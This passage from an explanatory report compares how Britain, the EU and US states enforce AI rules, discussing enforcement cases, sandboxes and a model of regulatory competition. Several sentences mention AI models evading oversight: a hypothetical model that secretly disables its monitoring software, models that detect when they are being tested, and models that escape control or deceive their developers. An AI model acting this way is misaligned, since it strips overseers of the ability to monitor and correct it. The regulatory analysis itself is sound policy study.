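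Penalties are often the strongest part of the older laws. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom's limit is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it (Mann, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, 2026). For Larkfield, the imaginary developer with revenue of $650 million, the maximum fine would be $26 million from the ICO and, if all its revenue counted, $65 million from Ofcom. California's frontier law allows $1 million per violation. Canada's privacy commissioner, by contrast, can investigate and publish his findings but can't issue orders or fines, and he has asked for both powers (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation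 into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

### Three ways to divide the work

In Britain, each regulator applies its own law in its own field, and none has general authority over AI developers. This arrangement works fairly well when a new model creates a problem for one industry. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model called Mythos that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Sun notes that within weeks the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement. These bodies know how banks work and which ones to contact. A statement like this can help banks prepare for a model, but it doesn't change how the developer tests it.

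The EU divides enforcement of its AI Act between a new central AI Office and existing national bodies. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, products that a provider builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the rules for other systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Many of them are market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale meet EU rules. For example, if a Spanish company sold a hiring tool that ran on an OpenAI model, the Spanish authorities would supervise the tool and the AI Office would supervise the model.

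The central office can request documents, test models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is the office's lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The national authorities depend on their own governments for money and staff, so one country may examine a hiring tool more closely than another.

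American legislatures have mostly given the new duties to existing departments. Under California's SB 53, developers send incident reports and summaries of their internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates responses to disasters such as wildfires. The attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, sues for penalties. New York placed its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers.

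Using existing agencies is cheap and quick to set up. An emergency office is used to receiving urgent reports, and a financial regulator is used to supervising companies that know more than it does. But neither was set up to judge AI models. California's division of labour could also cause delays, because the office that first hears of an incident can't sue over it.

Attorneys general also keep their older powers. In January 2026, California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over the Grok images, which fall far outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

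### What the agencies have done

By the end of 2026, existing agencies had a short record of AI enforcement, mostly under privacy and online safety law.

| Case | Opened | Latest known result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's Garante and Character.AI | November 2024 | Fine of €158,000 and an order to make changes, 3 July 2026 | Diritto.it |
| Ofcom and X, over Grok | 12 January 2026 | Assessing the evidence in October 2026, with no provisional decision | Mann; Ofcom |
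| Canada's privacy commissioner, X and xAI | 15 January 2026 | Finding that both broke privacy law, 11 June 2026 | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| EU AI Office and model developers | Late August 2026 | Requests for information; no fine apparent by early December 2026 | Mondaq |

In the Canadian investigation, a public body judged a company's own risk assessment, a step that the American frontier laws mostly leave out. xAI had assessed Grok's privacy risks in advance and rated the periodic generation of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. It hadn't considered that large numbers of people might try to generate them. When X updated its own assessment in March 2026, it presented the scandal as evidence that its incident response worked. The commissioner pointed out that the companies had taken more than ten days to introduce technical limits, and concluded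 that they had launched the tool without properly assessing its risks.

The companies argued that users were responsible for the pictures they requested. The commissioner rejected this, because X and xAI had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. He recommended that they suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, and he could not force them to. But they agreed to yearly independent audits, with statistics on how well the safeguards perform, and to regular checks for pictures that get past them. Those are substantial concessions to a regulator that could not issue fines, although X and xAI were also under investigation in other countries, where they could be penalized.

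Italy could fine Character.AI, but took much longer, with about 20 months between the start of the investigation and the decision. The fine is too small to matter much to a company that expects to profit from young users. The order attached to it probably matters more. The company had 120 days to improve its age checks, make children's profiles private by default, and stop children it had blocked from opening new accounts, according to Il Post's *Il Garante della privacy ha multato il chatbot Character.AI* (2026). The Garante can move faster when it restricts a product instead of punishing a company. In 2023 it briefly banned ChatGPT over age checks and data collection, according to Piscioneri's *Italy privacy watchdog fines Character.AI owner over age-check failures*.

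Ofcom opened its investigation a week after first contacting X about Grok, and nine months later had still not sent X even its provisional view. Its questions had some effect in the meantime. Investigators found that accounts whose age had not been verified could still see some pornography on X, and X fixed this. Grok's standalone app had been at least partly outside Ofcom's authority in February, but according to *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026), its developer also stopped British users from viewing, generating or sharing pornography on it.

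The ICO has also relied on persuasion. By October 2026, ten leading developers of general-purpose models had made, or promised to make, changes to how they comply with data protection law after the ICO intervened, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) claims earlier successes with Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO will next look at AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and that one of its officials has warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO's results are hard to evaluate, because some of the changes are still promises and the main evidence is the regulator's own account. They also concern personal data, so they are little evidence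 of whether the same method would make a dangerous model safer.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq dates the requests to the 29th, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks. A company that gives false or misleading answers can be fined, and if the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

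The Italian case took 20 months, so the lack of a fine after three is weak evidence about the Office's resolve. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to correct faults than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry in January 2024 into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. According to Sun, it published a report a year later but did not sue anyone.

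### The case for existing agencies

Guha and colleagues question the case for a new AI regulator in an article and in a shorter Stanford HAI brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023). A licensing agency would need criteria for granting licences and tests to apply before release, which they expect would take months, if not years, to establish. Because many fields use AI and many agencies already have some power over it, a "super-regulator" could also overlap or conflict with existing agencies. For example, a bank whose lending model discriminated against some applicants might have to answer to a financial regulator, a consumer regulator and the AI regulator, which could disagree about what the bank had to fix.

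Guha and colleagues also argue that an AI regulator may aim at the wrong target. A government worried that chatbots will help terrorists make biological weapons could restrict the chatbots, or it could tighten control over the laboratories and suppliers that any weapon-maker needs. The second option might work better, and it would fall to agencies that know biology. They compared ChatGPT's answers with Wikipedia and found the two similarly helpful to a would-be attacker. That comparison is now out of date because models have improved enormously, but the general point still holds, since better chatbots also make control over materials more valuable.

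The record since then partly supports the claim about speed. Existing agencies can open a case within days because they already have investigators, lawyers and a statute, but finishing one can take much longer. The AI Office, a new body, began sending formal requests within weeks of receiving its powers, although it had years to prepare while the EU wrote and phased in the law. Existing agencies probably have an advantage mainly before a new agency is set up.

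Guha and colleagues want to supplement what governments already have. Companies would report harmful incidents, and independent auditors would check companies' claims under government supervision, so that officials could learn about the risks without a huge increase in staff. American legislators have since moved in this direction. All three frontier laws require incident reports, and Illinois also requires audits.

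### The case for a specialist

The main difficulty with relying on sector regulators is that a general-purpose model does not belong to any one sector. Larkfield's model, for example, secretly disabled its monitoring software. In Britain, under the law as it stood in 2026, the ICO could act if the model had mishandled personal data, Ofcom if it were part of a service covered by the Online Safety Act, and a medical regulator if someone had sold it as a medical device. Otherwise, no regulator would clearly be responsible, even though secretly disabling monitoring may be the most worrying fault a model could have. In Europe the AI Office would be responsible, and in California Larkfield's managers would at least have to report the fault to the Office of Emergency Services if it met the legal definition.

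Expertise is also easier to use when it is in one place. Suppose a country can hire 60 people capable of testing frontier models. If twelve regulators each had five of them, each team would probably be too small to test a new model before its release. One team of 60 could do it and pass the results to the other regulators. The EU partly takes this approach, with an expert panel that serves the national authorities as well as the AI Office.

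The last argument is about capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. This can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on companies for information, hear from them far more often than from the public, and hope to work for them one day. The dependence on companies for information is severe in AI. Stanford HAI warns of "a dangerous dynamic" when legislators rely on the few private actors who know what the risks are, and the same would apply to an agency that can't test a model itself.

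It isn't clear that a new specialist body would resist capture better than existing agencies, although its supporters often present capture as a weakness of those agencies. A privacy regulator such as the ICO deals with thousands of companies, so no single AI developer is very important to it. An AI regulator would deal mostly with a handful of rich developers and recruit from the same small pool of experts, so it could be captured faster than the ICO, even with excellent staff. Licensing would increase the risk by favouring large companies that can afford the process. Mondaq reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in September 2026 that developers' requests for new regulation together with exemptions from competition law could be "moat digging", an attempt to keep smaller rivals out.

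There is little direct evidence yet that any AI enforcer has been captured. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, while campaigners urged it to use its powers early. A friendly tone does not by itself show capture, since the ICO and Ofcom have both obtained changes through talks. An agency's response when a company stops cooperating would be a better sign. Independent funding, limits on moving between agency and industry, and published reasons for dropping a case would make capture harder in either kind of agency.

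### Britain's sector approach under strain

Britain has given the sector approach about as fair a trial as any country could, because it has experienced regulators, large maximum fines and a government body, the AI Security Institute, with the skill to test frontier models. But in September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal framework "patchy and confused". It wanted a new law covering AI from development to use, an independent body to oversee it, stronger protection for people subject to automated decisions, and a statutory basis for the Institute, according to Mondaq.

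OpenAI also wants Britain to replace its sector approach with rules specific to AI and give the Institute a central role. A large developer would probably rather deal with one expert body than with a dozen regulators, and the new rules would bind its rivals too. OpenAI's support shows that a major developer would accept the idea, but it isn't strong evidence that the public would be safer.

Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model. Anthropic broke no law, because the Institute tests models only with the developer's agreement. The Institute could do nothing about the decision, even though the model was one of the most capable in the world, whereas Ofcom could fine a pornography company for ignoring a letter.

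The Institute has the technical staff but lacks the authority, and the strong powers of the ICO and Ofcom often don't apply. Giving the Institute a legal right to test models would fix the most obvious fault while leaving hospitals, banks and social networks with the regulators that know them. The Institute might lose some goodwill, because developers that now share information freely could start sending it through their lawyers. The committee's plan would allow a separate body to handle fines, which could limit that loss.

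None of this is law yet. The government has hinted at an AI bill for some time, but by mid-September 2026 it had not published a consultation on one, and the MPs who reported in November were still asking for a bill in the next session. According to Mondaq, any bill may go beyond the frontier safety issues that concern OpenAI and Anthropic. A broader bill could address more of the human rights committee's complaints, but it would probably take longer to pass. Until a bill passes, developers can decide whether to give the Institute access to a model before releasing it.

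## How different laws and local experience improve rules

Britain, the EU and the US states divide up AI enforcement differently, and nobody yet knows which division works best. Supporters of local lawmaking see such differences as an advantage because local laws can give people in each place the rules they want, and because governments that try different rules can learn from each other's results.

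These benefits don't always occur together. A law can suit its residents perfectly without offering any lessons to other legislatures, and legislatures elsewhere may learn a lot from a law that fails badly at home.

### Rules that fit the place

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard argument for adapting policy to each place in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If a policy affects only the people who live under it, and a uniform policy saves no money, then letting each place choose its own level leaves people at least as well off as any single level would.

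Suppose three places prefer laws with a strictness of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 requires no safety effort and 1 requires full effort. Each place's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness it prefers and the strictness it gets. The best uniform law has a strictness of 0.6, so the first and third places each lose 0.2² = 0.04 and the second loses nothing, for a total of 0.08. If each place sets its own strictness, the total loss is zero. Local choice matters much less when places mostly agree. If they preferred 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62, the total loss from a uniform 0.60 would be only 0.0008.

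This argument works well for laws on how people use AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, mention a Utah law that requires chatbots in various settings to identify themselves as artificial, and a California law that requires digital watermarks in AI-generated content. Utah can apply its rule to chatbots there without changing much for anyone in Ohio.

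It works less well for frontier models, because a developer usually builds and tests one model for every market. If the developer finds it cheapest to meet the strictest law everywhere, all three places get 0.8. The losses are then 0.16, 0.04 and 0, or 0.20 in total, which is more than double the cost of the uniform law. (Squaring the distance does treat a law that is too strict as being just as bad as one that is equally too weak. For catastrophic risks that seems wrong, and a place that wanted 0.4 might be quite happy to get a safer model.)

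The sums also assume that everyone in a place agrees. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% felt optimistic or excited, so many Californians will disagree with whatever the state does.

### The laboratory

The image of US states as laboratories comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925, Oklahoma began requiring a licence to make and sell ice, and officials could refuse one if a town already had enough ice makers. An established company sued Liebmann, a newcomer who had built a plant without a licence, and the Supreme Court struck down the requirement. Brandeis thought that a state should be free to try social and economic experiments "without risk to the rest of the country", though he did not claim that this law was wise.

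Learning from such an experiment takes four steps. A legislature enacts a rule, someone observes what happens, the legislature amends the rule, and other legislatures copy whatever worked.

States that try different rules are more likely to find one that works. Suppose each possible audit rule has a 40% chance of working. A single national rule then has a 40% chance, but if three US states each try a different rule, and the chances are independent, there is a 78% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6³). If all three adopt the same rule, the chance is still 40%. The other states can copy a successful rule only if someone finds out which one worked.

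### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are a good test because each legislature could see what the others had done. They followed SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), the bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, exposed them to new liability for critical harms, and made cloud companies monitor customers who trained AI.

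In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, roughly a study of where its capabilities were heading, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. No developer had operated under SB 1047, so the veto could not rest on experience with it. Newsom later signed a law with the same computing threshold, so his complaint about regulating models by size probably mattered less than his message suggests.

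Newsom then asked three prominent academics to lead a study, and their group, Bommasani and colleagues, published its final report in June 2025. The group studied what had happened in other industries, such as tobacco, where companies suppressed research into the harm their products caused. It did not endorse any bill. It also recorded how much AI had changed since the veto, including that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists and that models could often detect when someone was testing them. The group recommended protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and incident reporting, partly because these would produce the evidence that legislators lacked. Evidence influenced this step more than any other, although it was evidence about AI and older industries rather than about AI laws.

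SB 53 turned much of this advice into law. Legislators credited the expert group in the bill's opening findings, which AGORA reproduces, but they weakened the bill considerably before it reached the governor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators written shortly before the final votes, lists the changes and explains that they were meant to "address opposition concerns". Some appear in the table below. Others removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept developers' assessments of risks from internal use from the public. The committee cites no evidence that the stronger provisions would have failed.

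| | SB 53 before the cuts | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as large | Revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Over $100 million spent on computing for training | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Outside audit | From 2030 | None | Annual (accounts differ) | None | Annual, from 2028 |
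| Ban on risky releases | None | None | If the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Source | California Assembly committee; Phillips-Robins and Singer | California Assembly committee | Cooley | Cooley | Latham & Watkins; Davis Wright Tremaine |

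In June 2025, before California had finished SB 53, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill. Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace it with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the requirement that safety plans describe measures in detail, and gained a new oversight office, but they lost the ban on risky releases.

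Hochul had a substantive reason for changing the bill. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, she complained that the original version imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". But Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. New York was also probably not learning from California's results, because SB 53, the California law it copied, had not taken effect when Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call New York's alignment a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other legislatures follow California's lead.

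In July 2026, Illinois combined the California and New York laws. It took whistleblower protections from California, took the shorter deadline and higher fines for repeat violations from New York, and added an annual audit. Phillips-Robins and Singer had found an annual audit in a Michigan proposal when they compared bills in July 2025. They found none in New York's bill, although Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes one in the state's original act that the amendments removed.

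Trade groups argued that Illinois was moving too early, because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) replies that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the audit requirement itself will encourage people to develop the methods. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that the bill's House sponsor cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and alluded to Anthropic's Mythos model. These are reasons to worry about AI, but they provide little evidence of whether audits help. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, and the House passed it unanimously.

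In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary scheme for independent organisations to assess AI systems. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, says it carries out one of the expert group's main recommendations. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. California may therefore help to train the auditors that Illinois needs, even though its own frontier law doesn't require audits.

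Legislators clearly learned from each other during these two years, but mostly about which provisions could pass. That has some value, because a bill has to become law to protect anyone. But Brandeis's argument depends on legislators learning which laws work, and nobody had observed whether any of the provisions made AI safer.

### Supervised trials and Chinese pilots

Governments can also learn deliberately by running regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries a product under an agency's supervision, with some rules or penalties relaxed. Britain's financial regulator popularized the idea in 2016, and the EU's AI Act requires every member country to set up or join a sandbox for AI. Companies in these sandboxes that follow the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, but must still compensate anyone they harm.

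Utah offers a small example of a sandbox informing legislation. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which opened in 2024, can agree to relax penalties for a company while it studies the company's product. One of its first agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers. The office's work on the subject contributed to a 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots, so officials had studied the technology closely before the legislature regulated it.

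The evidence that sandboxes help companies is stronger than the evidence that they protect the public. Cornelli and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, found that entering the British financial sandbox increased the capital firms raised by about 15%. This shows that investors like sandboxes, but not that the products were safer. Even if they were, the sandbox might not be the reason, because companies that volunteer for supervision are probably more careful than the rest.

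Companies may also choose the laxest sandbox. If one country requires weekly safety data and a neighbour requires only a single report at the end, a company with a risky product has a reason to apply to the neighbour. Officials who judge their sandbox by the number of applicants also have a reason to relax their demands. Regulators would then learn the least about the products that need the closest monitoring. The AI Act provides for common rules on how sandboxes work, which are meant to limit this problem. For AI, the problem is still more a prediction than a finding, because most AI sandboxes are new.

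China has long used local trials, often testing a policy in a few places before adopting it nationally. In 2022, Shenzhen passed a local AI law that allowed trials of some low-risk products before national standards existed. The city also wrote rules for self-driving cars, including who is liable for accidents. National ministries began a wider pilot the following year.

In *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021), Shaoda Wang and David Yang examined the country's policy experiments since 1980 and found that more than 80% took place in localities that were richer than average. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the experiments succeed, which other places could not match when the policy went national. The central government did not fully correct for either problem, so it drew overly favourable conclusions. The data cover policy in general, but AI pilots are probably also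 skewed towards rich places because AI companies cluster in rich cities. A trial in Shenzhen may not show how well a rule would work in a poorer inland city with fewer engineers and inspectors.

### Why experience may teach too little

Governments may run too few experiments, as Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980). The government that tries something new bears the consequences if it fails, while others can copy a success for free. Suppose that testing an audit rule costs a US state $10 million and produces information worth $4 million to that state and to each of four others. The test is worth $20 million to the five states together but only $4 million to the one that pays for it, so each would rather wait for another state to run it.

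The 131 AI laws that US states enacted in 2025 are weak evidence against her argument, because the number of laws is a poor measure of experimentation when legislatures copy each other's text. Politicians can still win attention by going first, and Hochul boasted that New York was "setting the national standard". But legislatures may be more inclined to free-ride on measuring results, which is expensive, brings politicians little attention and benefits every other legislature.

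There is hardly any outcome data for the frontier laws yet. California's emergency office must produce annual summaries of safety incidents starting in January 2027. The summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, and the reports behind them are exempt from the public records law. They will also be hard to interpret, because ten reported incidents could reflect more dangerous models or more honest reporting by companies.

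Comparing the laws with each other won't reveal much about their effects, because they largely bind the same companies. A researcher could study a US state's rules on hiring tools by comparing its employers with those in a neighbouring state. But developers release the same model in California and Illinois, so any benefit from the Illinois audit would appear in both states. Researchers will mostly have to compare companies' behaviour before and after 2028, and much else will also have changed over that period.

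The most serious limit concerns catastrophes, because learning by trial and error requires errors that people can survive and correct. If a weak law allows an AI model to help start a pandemic, legislators elsewhere can't just note the mistake and choose a better rule, because the experiment would already have broken Brandeis's condition that it put nobody else at risk.

Bommasani and colleagues respond that governments can use evidence that doesn't require the harm to happen, such as simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. They are right, but the comparison is limited because physicists understand nuclear weapons much better than anyone understands frontier models.

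AI regulators could also learn from near misses, in which a model escapes control without hurting anyone, just as aviation authorities learn a lot from planes that almost collide. However, one of the cuts to SB 53 limited certain categories of reportable incidents to cases that cause harm. A developer that briefly loses control of a model may therefore have nothing to report, unless the model also deceived it in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The cut helped make the law easier for companies to accept, but it also gave up information that legislators could have used to improve the law.

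### What variety costs

The best-known figure for the cost of differing laws is about $600 billion. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that the federal government's finances would gain about that much by 2035 if Congress overrode US states' AI laws. The figure is often mistaken for what companies would spend on compliance. The association lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive notes.

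About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper procurement. Wagener assumes that AI makes workers 15% more productive and that uniform rules would increase its use by 20%, which gives a 3% saving on $1.3 trillion of professional services. The other $561 billion comes from extra tax revenue. He takes the Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5% by 2035, and attributes the entire increase to overriding the laws.

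That last step is very hard to defend, because it implies that AI would add nothing to the economy by 2035 if the laws stayed in place, even though companies were adopting AI quickly as those laws multiplied. If the laws prevented a tenth of the forecast growth, which would still be a large effect, the tax gain would be about $56 billion. The calculation also leaves out any harm the laws prevent. Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had used different growth assumptions and put the total gain at up to $269 billion. His estimate therefore depends heavily on the forecast he chooses.

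Differing laws still impose costs on companies, though nobody has measured them well. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that 65% of small businesses worry about the costs of conflicting state and local AI rules. The Chamber is a business lobby, and this figure doesn't show how much companies spend. But a small firm selling hiring software in twenty US states could plausibly face large legal bills relative to its revenue.

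The usual reply is that the laws for frontier developers are converging. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as "essentially a national framework". Tech:NYC (2025), a New York industry group, welcomed the alignment with California's law as a step away from a patchwork of rules. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty.

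Omaar objects in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* that companies must still make duplicate filings, follow different deadlines and pay New York's fees, and that complying with one US state's law doesn't satisfy another's. She adds that either California's deadline is inadequate or New York's shorter one is unnecessary.

Her point about duplication is fair, but the burden on frontier developers looks modest. A company like Larkfield could use one framework, meet the shortest deadline everywhere and send the same reports to three offices. Companies with over $500 million in revenue can afford that. Omaar's dilemma about deadlines is weaker, because nobody knows in advance which deadline works better, and trying both is one way to find out. But the convergence reply covers only three similar laws on frontier models and doesn't help the small firm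 with the hiring software.

Convergence also reduces the benefit of having several laws. Three identical laws are easy for developers to follow, but they test only one approach. Illinois found a reasonable compromise by keeping most of the shared text and adding a major requirement of its own, an audit. Developers can reuse most of their existing paperwork, and legislators elsewhere can watch how the audit works. US states could reduce the paperwork further by accepting each other's filings. Similarly, California and New York already allow developers to meet their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal rule, if officials designate one.

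## Why competition for firms can lower standards

A legislature may loosen an AI law because part of it doesn't work in practice, or just because a rival government has a looser one. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether such competition between governments leaves people with weaker rules than they want. They were mostly thinking about pollution, but the argument depends on a few assumptions that are fairly easy to compare with the AI industry.

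### How the race works

Suppose two countries each have one large AI developer, and both require six months of safety tests on any model developed within their borders. The first country cuts this to three months. Its developer now launches earlier and wins customers abroad, or the other country's developer opens a laboratory there to qualify for the shorter tests. Ministers in the second country see jobs and tax revenue leaving, so they cut their own tests to three months. Neither developer now has a head start, so sales return to roughly where they were, but both countries have half the testing they had before.

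The first country may cut its tests even if it expects its rival to follow, because a temporary lead is still valuable and letting the rival cut first would be worse. Two developers that each profit from skipping tests face the same problem, but a law can solve it by fining any developer that skips them. No legislature has the authority to penalize both countries in the same way.

A government can gain from weaker rules by attracting firms from elsewhere or by helping the firms it already has. To attract firms, it has to relax rules that depend on where a developer works, such as rules on how the developer trains models or uses them internally. Relaxing a rule on sales doesn't attract firms, because the rule applies to any firm that sells there, wherever it is based. For example, Larkfield, the imaginary developer, couldn't escape New York's RAISE Act by moving its offices to Texas unless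 it also gave up its customers in New York.

Even if no firm would relocate, a government can relax its rules to let its own developers spend less or release sooner, and so take business from foreign rivals. It is hard to imagine an American developer moving to China to avoid American law, but American politicians can still worry that strict rules will make American developers lose customers to Chinese ones. Relaxing a rule on sales is a poor way to give domestic firms an advantage, because it also helps the foreign firms that sell in the country.

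Both motives therefore apply most strongly to rules on development, which are also the most likely to catch an unaligned model before anyone uses it. A government would gain much less by relaxing its rules on how local hospitals use chatbots.

Weak rules don't prove that governments have competed for firms. Revesz (1997), in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, points out that a US state whose politicians undervalue clean air will have lax rules even if no firm can move. California's cuts to SB 53 may have resulted from ordinary lobbying. If so, an agreement with other governments to stop competing would not have prevented them.

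### A model of two countries

A simple model of competition between governments, with invented numbers, illustrates what drives the race to lower standards and where it stops. The model is not a published result.

Each country chooses a strictness, s, between 0 and 1. If country i chooses sᵢ and its rival chooses sⱼ, the welfare of country i is:

Wᵢ = g(sⱼ − sᵢ) − c·sᵢ − (h/2)(1 − sᵢ)²

In the first term, g measures what a country gains by being less strict than its rival, or loses by being stricter. The second term is the cost of complying with the law. The third is the harm AI does at home, which grows faster and faster as the law gets weaker. Let g = 0.2, c = 0.1 and h = 1.

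If country i acts alone, it takes its rival's strictness as given. A slightly stricter law costs it g + c for each unit of strictness and prevents h(1 − sᵢ) of harm. It should tighten the law until the two are equal:

- h(1 − sᵢ) = g + c
- sᵢ = 1 − (g + c)/h = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

If the countries choose together, they maximise the sum of their welfare. One country's gain from undercutting is the other's loss, so the two g terms cancel and only the cost of compliance and the harm remain:

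- h(1 − s) = c
- s = 1 − c/h = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

The table shows the welfare of countries A and B at these two levels. All the numbers are negative because the model includes the costs of AI and of regulating it, but not the benefits of AI.

| | B chooses 0.9 | B chooses 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 0.9 | A: −0.095, B: −0.095 | A: −0.135, B: −0.075 |
| A chooses 0.7 | A: −0.075, B: −0.135 | A: −0.115, B: −0.115 |

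Whatever B does, country A is 0.02 better off at 0.7 than at 0.9, and B is in the same position. So both choose 0.7 and end up 0.02 worse off than if both had stayed at 0.9.

Competition leaves standards well above zero, because each country still suffers the harm that its own weak law allows. With these values of c and h, a country would abandon its law entirely only if g reached 0.9. Each country's loss from competition is g²/(2h), so halving g to 0.1 cuts the loss by three quarters, to 0.005. It also raises strictness to 0.8.

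The model's formula for A's choice doesn't include Country B's strictness, so A would choose 0.7 even if B never responded. This simplifies the race, since real governments may well react to each other, and the history of pollution law offers some evidence on how. The model also leaves out harm that crosses borders, which would give each country even less reason to be strict.

### The case that competition does no harm

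The problem depends on g, and g is zero under some conditions. Oates and Schwab's *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988) describes local governments that compete for investment by choosing a tax on capital and a standard for local pollution. Capital can move anywhere, while workers stay where they are and earn higher wages when more capital arrives. Every government might therefore be expected to allow more pollution to attract jobs.

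Instead, they found that each government chooses what is best for society as a whole. It sets a net tax of zero, so firms pay only for the services they use, such as police and fire protection. It then tightens its pollution standard until slightly cleaner air would cost residents as much in lost wages as it is worth to them.

Suppose a factory will move to a town if the town relaxes a rule. The relaxed rule would save the factory $4 million a year and do $6 million of harm to residents. If the factory's taxes only cover the services it uses, the town can gain at most the $4 million, and only if the factory passes all of it on in wages. The town should refuse, because undercutting other towns would leave its residents at least $2 million a year worse off.

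Suppose the factory also pays the town $10 million a year more than the town spends on services for it. The town should accept, because it comes out $4 million ahead even if wages don't rise. The town that loses the factory is $10 million worse off. Counting the factory's savings, the two towns and the factory together lose $2 million a year.

In the two-country model, g represents that $10 million, which one country gains directly from the other. Wages that the country's own workers lose under a stricter rule are a real cost of safety, so they belong in c. Under Oates and Schwab's assumptions, g is zero and each country acting alone chooses 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so an agreement between them would not improve the outcome.

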